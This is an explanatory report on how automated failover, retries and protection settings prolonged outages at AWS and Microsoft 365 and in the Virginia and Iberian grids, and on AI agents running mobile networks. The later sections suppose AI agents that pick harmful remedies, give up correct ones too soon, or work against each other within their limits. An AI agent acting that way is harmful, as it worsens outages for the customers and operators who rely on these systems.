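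The US government has tried to get organizations to patch more selectively and faster. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to prioritize patches by real-world risk instead of technical severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The government also shortened the deadline for fixes to three days, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. Three days is enough time for the stages in the example above, provided that faults appear quickly.

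Some faults stay hidden for weeks or months. Google's faulty code sat unused for two weeks, and one of the bugs behind Microsoft's November outage went undetected for three months. Making the new code run during testing would be a better way to catch such faults than waiting longer between stages, because the delay would have to last weeks. For example, engineers could add a rule of the new kind in one region and leave some of its fields blank.

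Security specialists disagree about how avoidable the disruption is. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that it is a necessary phase and should ease once companies have fixed the underlying flaws. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs to prevent a collapse. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the outages a failure of implementation. Shah argued that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else depends on the faulty code, and that the person who approves the patch may not know either. Steinhauer may be right that the volume will fall, but banks still have to install this month's patches, and Shah's point suggests keeping a record of which systems depend on one another.

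Companies can sometimes gain time by blocking an attack at the firewall while they test the patch. Cloudflare caused an outage on December 5, 2025, while strengthening its firewall for this purpose, so emergency protections need testing too. AI agents could speed up testing by trying each patch on a copy of the company's systems. The copy would have to include old equipment and unusual settings, which a company cannot reproduce if it has no record of them.

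## AWS in 2025 and Microsoft 365 in 2026: automatic recovery that prolonged or spread an outage

In the Google and Cloudflare outages, most services recovered soon after engineers removed the faulty data. Recovery can take much longer if the software meant to restore a service adds to its load or takes working machines out of service. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, engineers repaired a faulty record in under three hours on October 20, 2025, but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's business email service collapsed worldwide within about 20 minutes because automatic failover kept moving traffic from failed servers to working ones, which then failed too.

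The automation in both cases was conventional. Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Amazon traced its outage to a timing flaw between two copies of an ordinary program.

### How two programs erased an address

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the internet addresses of its load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers. According to AWS's postmortem, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, software keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date as machines fail or join.

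A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. A second program, the Enactor, copies the plan into DNS. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centers, so that updates continue if one breaks. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

The failure in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's regions, needed two Enactors to collide at a bad moment (the plan numbers are invented):

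1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan and begins to apply it, but runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner writes many more plans in the meantime. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is out of date by now.
4. Enactor B cleans up by deleting plans much older than its own. Plan 100 is one of them, so every address in DynamoDB's record disappears.

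The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair the record by hand. Engineers call this kind of flaw a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. It was possible here because the system ran backup Enactors, so one could overtake another. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped plan 100, and a rule against deleting the plan in use would have kept the addresses.

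The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19. Engineers identified the problem 50 minutes later and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. The effects went well beyond Amazon's own products, and heise online's *AWS Outage* notes that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

### A backlog that could not clear

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, still could not start new ones after DynamoDB returned, though those already running kept working. To start a virtual server, EC2's management software must hold a lease, a temporary record that it keeps renewing, on the physical machine. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. EC2 treated machines without a lease as unavailable and reported too little capacity to customers, although the machines were fine.

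At 2:25 a.m. the management software began to renew leases across the region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

Suppose a manager program can set up 100 leases a minute, works on all of them at once and abandons any attempt that takes longer than ten minutes. If 800 machines need leases, the work takes eight minutes and every attempt succeeds. If 5,000 need them, the work would take 50 minutes, so every attempt expires when it is a fifth complete. The manager runs constantly but sets up no leases. If it took the machines in groups of 800, it could finish all 5,000 in 50 minutes.

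AWS had no procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several other steps first. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues. All machines had leases again by 5:28.

Hours of delayed updates then reached the next program in the chain all at once, creating another backlog. This program sends each new virtual server the network settings it needs to communicate. Until 10:36 a.m., customers could start a virtual server but might have to wait before it could connect to anything. Engineers removed the last limits on launches at 1:50 p.m.

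### Health checks that removed working machines

A health check regularly tests whether a machine responds, and software stops sending traffic to machines that fail. That morning, AWS's load-balancing service put new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Although nothing was wrong with the servers, they alternately failed and passed the checks, so the software kept removing them and putting them back.

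The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered a larger failover, which took load-balancing capacity out of service in whole groups of data centers. This left some customers with too little capacity for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, and all the healthy machines came back into use.

Other automated responses caused similar problems. After health checks failed, software shut down servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 could not reliably start replacements. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically started jobs to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, so the jobs piled up until engineers stopped more from joining the queue. Some Redshift customers did not regain service until early the next morning, long after the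 rest of AWS had recovered.

On October 20, 2025, AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but customers still could not open support cases. The site would have bypassed its account-checking system if that system had not responded. But the system returned wrong answers, and the site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. That is a good safeguard because it does not depend on knowing why the checks failed, and if half of all machines suddenly appear to be broken, the checks themselves may well be at fault.

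### How failover can bring down the remaining servers

Moving work from a failed server to a working one is safe only if the working one has spare capacity. Suppose ten servers share a load of 850 units equally, so each carries 85, and each can carry at most 100. If one fails, the other nine carry about 94 each and customers notice nothing. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to carry about 106 each, which is over their limit. When one of those fails, the load on each of the other seven rises to about 121, and they fail too.

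The eight servers could have kept running by refusing 50 of the 850 units. About 6 percent of requests would have failed instead of all of them. Failover software that always reassigns every request to another server can't do this.

A hidden defect can use up a service's safety margin before any server fails. Suppose a bug makes each server freeze at 90 units of load instead of 100. At 85 units everything still works, so nobody finds the bug. But losing one server raises the load on each of the others to 94, and they all freeze, even though the operator had planned for the service to survive that loss.

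### Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026

Microsoft's outage resembled the example with the hidden bug. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a defect in Windows on its network gateways, the servers through which customers reach Exchange Online, the company's business email service. Only the configuration used for Exchange Online had the defect, which made servers stop responding under heavy load. The company lists three conditions that exposed it:

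- Planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateways in service.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft regards this combination as within normal limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. But with almost 14 percent of gateway capacity out of service, the remaining servers already had to carry about 16 percent more than usual before any Teams traffic arrived. An earlier failover had sent them that traffic about 15 hours before the outage.

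Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) describes the defect as lock contention. A lock lets only one of a server's processor cores use a piece of shared data at a time, while the others wait. If each request takes two milliseconds of processing and needs the lock for a tenth of a millisecond, the lock limits the server to 10,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with eight cores can process only 4,000 a second, so it never reaches that limit. One with 64 cores could process 32,000, so its cores would have to wait for the lock.

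Microsoft ran its load tests on servers with fewer cores than those in production and with a different mix of traffic, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. The faulty code therefore passed and ran worldwide for more than three months. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames that month's failures on companies that replace experienced developers with AI-written code. The published details of this outage give that argument little support, because the tests would have missed the bug whether a person or an AI had written it.

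Once some gateways stopped responding, software automatically moved their traffic to other gateways, which made those more likely to hit the same defect. More than 80 percent of the gateways eventually stopped responding.

### What the traffic data showed

Kentik, which Infoblox owns, combines traffic records from many internet providers, and its data gives an outside view of the collapse. Traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:34 UTC, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half of their normal traffic. Traffic had fallen in London, Brazil and India by 17:52, and it fell in Singapore soon after. An hour into the outage, Exchange traffic was down 84 percent.

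The local times support Microsoft's account of redirected traffic. It was after 11 at night in India and about 2 a.m. in Singapore, so offices there were unlikely to be causing their own peak in traffic. But the distant servers had the same defect, which made them fail easily, so the outage was a common-mode fault as well as a cascading failure.

Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure within one region. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published the company's first explanation, acknowledged that the partitions had not contained this failure. One likely reason is that a partition that receives traffic redirected from a failing region also takes on that region's overload.

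Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to other gateways, so their traffic stayed close to its usual daily pattern, although an earlier switch by Teams had helped cause the gateway overload. Exchange Online had no other route.

### Retries and metastable failure

When an email program gets no answer, it usually tries again. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and its customers send 900. If a short fault makes requests fail and customers' programs try each one three times, the service will receive 2,700 requests a second.

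Retries alone would not keep the service down. A program retries only after its last attempt has failed, so each customer request has at most one attempt still worth answering. If the service discarded expired attempts, it could complete 1,000 requests a second against a demand of 900 and would soon catch up.

But suppose expired requests still use capacity. The queue is now so long that each request reaches the front after the program that sent it has stopped waiting. The service spends all its capacity on answers that nobody will receive, so every request fails and its sender tries again. These retries keep the load at 2,700 requests a second after the original fault has gone.

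This is a metastable failure, a term that Infoblox takes from a 2021 paper by Bronson and colleagues. With the same 900 customer requests a second, the service can either work perfectly or fail completely, and it tends to stay in whichever state it is in. A brief disturbance is enough to bring it down, but a modest improvement does not bring it back:

| Remedy | Requests arriving per second | Capacity per second | Result |
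|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,700 | 1,000 | Stays down |
| Add 50 percent more capacity | 2,700 | 1,500 | Stays down |
| Turn away half of the customers | 1,350 | 1,000 | Stays down |
| Turn away two-thirds of the customers | 900 | 1,000 | Recovers, then readmits the others gradually |
| Limit retries to 10 percent of normal requests | 990 | 1,000 | Recovers slowly |
| Discard expired requests | 2,700 | 1,000 | Recovers, because all the work is useful |

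The table assumes that the service can refuse or discard a request using almost no computing capacity, and that rejected customers do not immediately retry. Limiting retries is the cheapest remedy, but the limit has to be built into customers' software before the outage begins, because a cloud provider may have no way to update millions of phones during one.

Kentik's data shows a similar but smaller surge at Microsoft. Within an hour, connection attempts rose as much as 68 percent above normal, while responses fell to about 73 percent below it. When servers came back, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again, according to Lamanna.

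Retries probably do not explain the whole overnight outage. Attempts eased as the hours passed, but responses stayed low until the morning. The American peak had ended by then, so the outage had outlasted one of its triggers, as the definition requires. But the defect also remained on the servers until Microsoft's fix arrived, and the company admitted that its automatic recovery had not been designed for so many unresponsive machines. AWS's lease backlog is a clearer example, because EC2 began to recover only when engineers reduced the load, almost two hours after they had repaired DynamoDB.

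The waiting traffic also affected how Microsoft could apply its fix. If an operator uses a staged rollout during such a surge and restores only 5 percent of its servers first, all the waiting customers may connect to those few and bring them down. Microsoft repaired large blocks at once, sometimes more than half of a region, which is riskier if the fix is faulty. Rogers avoided the problem in 2022 by limiting how quickly phones could rejoin its network, which allows smaller steps but keeps some customers waiting longer.

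### How long email was down, and who was hurt

*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft 's figure for the length of the outage is 23 hours and 50 minutes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, puts the start at 16:20 UTC, more than an hour before the collapse in Kentik's data. Kentik dates the first signs of recovery to about 11:20 the next morning, almost 18 hours after the collapse, and Redmond's own email was out for nearly 18 hours. These figures are compatible with Microsoft's, which includes periods when only some customers had trouble. Traffic was about 6 percent above normal by 18:10 UTC on November 13, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

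Kehoe (2026) noted in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that more than 90 countries and territories each produced at least 1,000 problem reports on Downdetector. The worst known harm was at a theme park hotel in Germany. Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that the outage blocked warnings about chlorine there and 15 guests were injured. The outage did not release the chlorine, but it disabled a protection people relied on, which is why a safety alarm needs a second route that does not pass through an office email provider.

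The outage also weakened protection against malicious email. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports delays in a feature that removes dangerous messages after delivery. When the safety check on a link could not run, some users may also have seen an option to skip it. All delayed business email eventually arrived, but some messages to long-inactive personal accounts expired and bounced.

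### Would an AI operator break the loop?

The best argument for using AI agents in such outages is that engineers were slow to find the remedy. At AWS, engineers took almost two hours after the repair of DynamoDB to decide to limit the work reaching EC2's managers. At Microsoft, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while the data they needed was scattered across several internal systems, according to memos that Reuters obtained. Microsoft now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to help engineers diagnose them. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the memos.

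An agent with access to all of those systems could probably recognize a growing queue of expired requests within minutes. The many postmortems companies have published might also help it identify the pattern. Microsoft's reported plan is a cautious use of agents because a wrong diagnosis does no damage until an engineer acts on it.

An agent that could also make changes might easily add another loop. AWS recovered by refusing customers' requests, restarting the managers and switching off a safety mechanism. An agent instructed to reduce errors could treat the first and third steps as harmful, and might start replacement servers or move traffic instead. AWS's conventional software had already made both of those mistakes that morning.

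Even an agent that chose the right remedy might give it up too soon. In the retry example, turning away half of the customers brings no improvement, but turning away two-thirds restores the service. An agent that tries small changes and reverses any that don't help would never reach two-thirds. Engineers can make the same mistake. To avoid it, an agent would need to estimate how much load the service must lose, rather than just keep whatever seems to help.

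Agents that work for different customers could also overload a backup region. Suppose 500 companies use a cloud region that fails, and each has an agent that moves its work to the nearest healthy region. Each move makes sense for the company, but if the second region has room for only 200 companies, the moves could bring it down as well. Fixed failover scripts already carry this risk. Agents could increase it if they react faster or look for spare capacity in more places. They could reduce it if they can see how full the second region is and move in turn.

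Engineers led the repairs in both outages, so neither is direct evidence of how an AI agent would have performed. AWS is building tests that put EC2's lease recovery under load to catch future faults. An operator could give an agent the same kind of test, with a service already stuck in a retry loop, and see whether the agent reduces the load or keeps restarting servers.

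## Virginia 2024 and Iberia 2025: automatic protection on the power grid

The failovers at AWS and Microsoft moved work between servers. Data centers also have a failover for electricity, which switches them to batteries and diesel generators when the grid's voltage dips. On July 10, 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts. On April 28, 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power.

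The equipment followed fixed settings in both cases, and neither official review attributes any part of the events to AI.

### Three dips in a minute

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, reviewed the 2024 event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared the fault within a few hundredths of a second, as it should. During that time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

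Many short circuits are temporary, such as when a branch touches a line and falls away. Utilities therefore let a line reconnect automatically to see whether the fault has gone. This line tried three times from each end, but the fault was permanent:

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 2 |
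| 3 | 15.9 | One end tries again | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end tries again | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end makes its last attempt | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt | 2 |

When the voltage dips, a data center's battery system takes over immediately, and it usually switches the data center back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some owners had added a rule that counts dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the data center moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

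The last column shows that a small change in timing would have prevented the clash between the two systems. If the second round of attempts had begun just over a minute after the first dip, and the third had followed at the same interval as before, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. This change would have delayed restoring the line by about 45 seconds after some temporary faults.

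The counting rule is reasonable for a single building, because switching to backup causes little disruption and a power failure could stop thousands of servers. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, argued that companies had made their data centers disconnect together by copying the same designs from campus to campus. Like the preset limits on Optus's routers, the rule protected each machine but created a common-mode fault.

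### Too much power for too little demand

When demand suddenly falls, generators briefly produce more power than customers use and speed up. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal value, so operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC considered neither change dangerous, but warned that a larger drop in demand could be.

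Larger losses followed. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, a similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. Then, on July 22, 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line removed about 3,800. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts left first. Their departure pushed the voltage up, and a second group using 1,099 megawatts disconnected because of the high voltage. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

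The 2026 event involved feedback as well as shared settings, because a second wave followed the first. The second wave was 37 percent of the size of the first, so *g* in the earlier feedback formula was about 0.37. At that rate, a third wave of about 400 megawatts would have followed, but PJM described only two. The grid withstood both waves, and operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

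### What NERC has advised and required

NERC first responded by advising grid companies, in a January 2025 review of the 2024 event, to study how much demand a fault could remove and to take data centers into account when they set reconnection attempts.

In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC advised grid companies to collect the settings of data centers' backup systems, install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal. The companies had to reply by August 3, but NERC could not penalize them for ignoring the advice. The alert did not bind data centers, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

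Binding rules are close. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit standards by the end of the year. The drafts NERC opened for comment cover the data planners need, communication with grid operators, and coordination of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). They would apply to computing sites that use 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

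The first set of standards leaves out the most direct remedy, a minimum requirement for ride-through (staying connected during a brief disturbance). Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reported that NERC would not address this until 2027. PJM has drafted its own requirement, and one in Texas took effect in August 2026. Savalia acknowledged that some existing equipment cannot ride through these dips and changing it could take years. Until then, utilities could reduce the risk by spacing out their reconnection attempts, though this would not help in an event like the one in 2026, which took only one fault.

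### How the voltage rose in Spain

Voltage on a large grid depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it.

A panel of 49 experts investigated the Iberian blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. In ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel traces the first significant voltage swings to 10:30 that morning. Power then began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by a standard procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range when the first plants disconnected:

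| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first and last events were only 24 seconds apart. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, which changed the flows on the grid and pushed the voltage up further. The first three groups produced about 2,000 megawatts, less than a tenth of the roughly 25,600 megawatts Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation.

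The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spain's higher limit left little margin before protection systems disconnected power plants. Many plants also had protection settings that did not match the official requirements or the needs of the grid.

An emergency system automatically cut off customers, as it does when generators fail and the frequency drops. Disconnecting them can restore the balance between supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel concluded that the system could not stop a blackout of this kind. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) notes that the blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excess voltage.

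### Where more automation would have helped

Spain's power plants could disconnect in a fraction of a second, but much of the equipment for lowering the voltage was slow. Operators switched shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use. They did not have time to connect the rest.

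Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant halved its output, it also halved its help in limiting the voltage. Conventional plants were supposed to adjust to the voltage, but some did not adjust enough, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

A closed control loop that measured voltage and adjusted reactive power would have been better than either arrangement. The panel recommended more such voltage control and said the technology already exists. The blackout is therefore poor evidence against automation in general. The automatic equipment mostly protected individual plants, and protecting the whole grid depended largely on people who had seconds to act.

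### Mobile networks on batteries

A mobile tower draws power from the grid and usually has a battery for outages. A battery that stores 12 kilowatt-hours can run a tower that uses 3 kilowatts for four hours, or for eight if the operator switches off half the equipment. Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, so a tower with that battery and no generator would have shut down in many places hours before the power returned.

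Internet traffic fits this pattern. Cloudflare's data showed Portuguese traffic immediately falling about 50 percent below its level a week earlier, and about 90 percent below within five hours. Spanish traffic was down about 60 percent at first and about 80 percent later. The first drop probably came mostly from home and office equipment without batteries, and the later one from towers and phones running out of power. The data does not distinguish the two causes, so it does not show exactly how long the mobile networks lasted.

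Once a tower stops, nearby customers lose calls and mobile data. Emergency calls through a rival network were possible during the Optus outage, but they are less likely to work in a blackout because rival towers are losing power too.

Grid operators also need telecommunications to restart power plants and reconnect regions in the right order, and the expert panel's recommendations for restoring power included communication. If an operator relies on public mobile networks for this work, a long blackout can cut off the phone service it needs to restore power. Failing phone service could not have caused the collapse itself, because the grid collapsed in seconds, while most towers still had battery power.

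### A model of two networks that need each other

The best-known theory of this two-way dependence is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010). Its example is a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which failing power stations shut down communication equipment, and this caused more power stations to fail.

The model has two networks, one for power and one for communication. Links within each network are random, and each power station depends on one randomly chosen communication node, which depends on it in return. The cascade then works as follows:

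1. Some power stations fail at random, and their communication partners fail with them.
2. The failures split the communication network into pieces. Only nodes in the largest piece keep working.
3. Every power station whose partner has just failed also fails, which splits the power network further.
4. The failures go back and forth until no more nodes are lost.

The outcome follows from a short equation. Let *p* be the share of power stations that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node, and *x* the share of nodes still working at the end. In a single large network, a node must survive the initial failure and have at least one link to the working cluster:

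*x* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

In the coupled model, the node and its partner must both have such a link, so the second factor appears twice:

*x* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kx*))²

With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Initial failures | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
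| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only when 75 percent of its nodes fail. The coupled networks look only slightly weaker at first, then collapse completely when between 38 and 39 percent of their nodes fail. An operator who extrapolated from smaller failures would have little warning of the collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make a single network more resistant to random failures, make coupled networks more fragile. When nodes are paired at random across the networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node that fails early.

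### Why real networks differ from the model

A telecom tower usually takes power from a nearby substation, and one substation may supply many towers, so real power and telecom networks are not coupled at random. Telecom companies put generators at their most important sites, and power companies often run their own communication lines. Batteries also delay the second step of the cascade by hours, which gives engineers time to intervene.

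The model also treats a power station as working whenever it belongs to the largest connected piece. On a real grid, a connected station can still shut down because the voltage is too high, as happened in Spain. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how close a particular country's grid is to collapse.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) also objected that the simple model leaves out how communication lets operators act during a cascade, for example by reducing demand before more lines overload. When they simulated power flows and control in more detail, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case.

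Their result is more relevant to actual grids, but it depends on communication continuing to work. The abrupt collapse in the original model is still a useful warning about systems that rely on each other constantly and have no backup.

### What AI controls on the grid

Engineers have little opportunity to use AI in the fastest protection equipment. The Virginia line's equipment had to clear each fault in less than a tenth of a second, and engineers want to know beforehand exactly how such equipment will respond. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. People and conventional programs then decide which plants should run.

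AI has more direct control over equipment that customers and investors own. Some battery owners let software decide when to buy and sell power. In 2018 the AI lab DeepMind reported that its system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centers. An earlier version had only made recommendations to staff. The new system chose settings every five minutes, within safety limits, and staff could take back control.

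These systems can affect the grid without access to its controls. In Spain, some plants had no limit on how quickly they could change output, and their changes sometimes moved the voltage as abruptly as switching major equipment. If many AI-run batteries responded to the same price in the same second, the effect could be similar. A limit on how fast each site may change its output or demand would reduce that risk, and grid operators could enforce it without knowing what software the owner uses.

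## AI controllers in mobile networks that work against one another

AI has more direct control over mobile networks than over the power grid. Operators use AI programs to move phones between cells, allocate radio capacity and save energy, and some of these programs act without waiting for an engineer. Several may run in the same cells, each from a different company and with its own goal, so one can undo what another has just done even when both work as designed.

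The outages at Rogers, Optus and the FAA did not begin this way. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small laboratory tests.

### What operators let AI decide

Deutsche Telekom has an AI agent that changes settings in its live network. The agent, RAN Guardian, works on the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to towers. It runs on Google's Gemini language model and went live in Germany in November 2025, according to a company announcement by Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. An earlier announcement by Geelen explains that several agents divide the work:

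1. One agent searches websites and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size.
2. Another checks whether nearby antennas have enough capacity, monitors them during the event and recommends changes if they fill up.
3. A third carries out the changes, such as reallocating capacity, and records the results.

In its first month, RAN Guardian started more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. During Carnival in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted all five. Carnival therefore tested the agent's planning well but gave little evidence of how it copes with overload.

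Deutsche Telekom still requires human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*). The company lets agents decide most other actions, and a human team reviews what they do, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. This division is sensible for a single dangerous command, but it offers less protection against two controllers that keep reversing each other, because each change is small and routine and would not need approval.

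Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's network controller across the United States in 2026. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon already uses the controller to run its own program, which automatically switches home-internet customers between radio technologies. Verizon is also moving from scripts to AI agents that act across different parts of the network, and it sets the agents' goals and limits (Blackman, 2026, *Where the agentic world kicks in*).

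Other operators are more cautious. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes an industry whose agents analyze data, find faults and recommend actions, and which aims to let them act independently in the longer term. TM Forum has urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify what they do (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). Verifying each agent separately might not reveal a conflict between agents, because each may stay within its limits.

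### Reported benefits

Deutsche Telekom first said that RAN Guardian cut the time needed to manage a major event from roughly an hour to a few minutes, and in a newer announcement said it cut the time from hours to about a minute. Neither announcement explains how the company measured this or gives the number of times engineers had to reverse the agent's changes.

T-Mobile says its autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe US winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. That number measures the software's activity, not how many customers it kept connected.

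China Mobile reports that reaching level 4 in its operations centers cut repair times and maintenance labor by about 30 percent each. In a trial of AI-driven network operations in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6 percent and repair times by 6 percent. Both companies supplied their own figures, but Telkomsel's are easier to attribute to the software because they come from one trial in one region. China Mobile may have made many other changes while reaching level 4.

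The Chinese equipment maker Huawei worked with China Mobile on a "Dark NOC", a network operations center that needs very little human intervention. The two companies received a TM Forum award for it in September 2025, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. The award is not an independent assessment, because three months earlier TM Forum had launched a campaign with Huawei, Telefónica and Orange to speed up the move to level 4.

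TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress toward level 4 in November 2025. A year later it gave out more than 35 validations at a similar event (TeleSemana, 2026, *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas*). But the association has found its scoring tool too subjective and is revising it.

Surveys suggest that highly autonomous networks are still rare. TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies, and 21 percent put their company at level 3 or above, up from 19 percent the year before. In a sample of that size, the increase amounts to two or three people. Almost a third had introduced generative AI into network operations, according to TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*. GSMA Intelligence found that more than two-thirds of operators were at level 2 or below, and the consulting firm Accenture put 79 percent at level 0 or 1. IBM's *Navigating autonomous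 networks* found that 6 percent had highly autonomous networks.

Operators also seem to use the word "autonomous" loosely. In RADCOM's *HR AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025), 47 percent said their monitoring and fault-finding already ran autonomously for specific tasks. But 64 percent said they were unlikely to deploy closed control loops or planned to do so only in two to three years. At least 11 percent must have given both answers, perhaps because their software finds faults but people make the changes.

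A network does not need to be highly autonomous for controllers to conflict. Two closed control loops in the same cell are enough.

### The Open RAN controller

Operators have traditionally bought a tower's equipment and its control software from the same supplier. Open RAN is a set of standards that lets them combine products from different companies. Operators can install applications on an Open RAN controller, and each application controls particular settings in the radio network.

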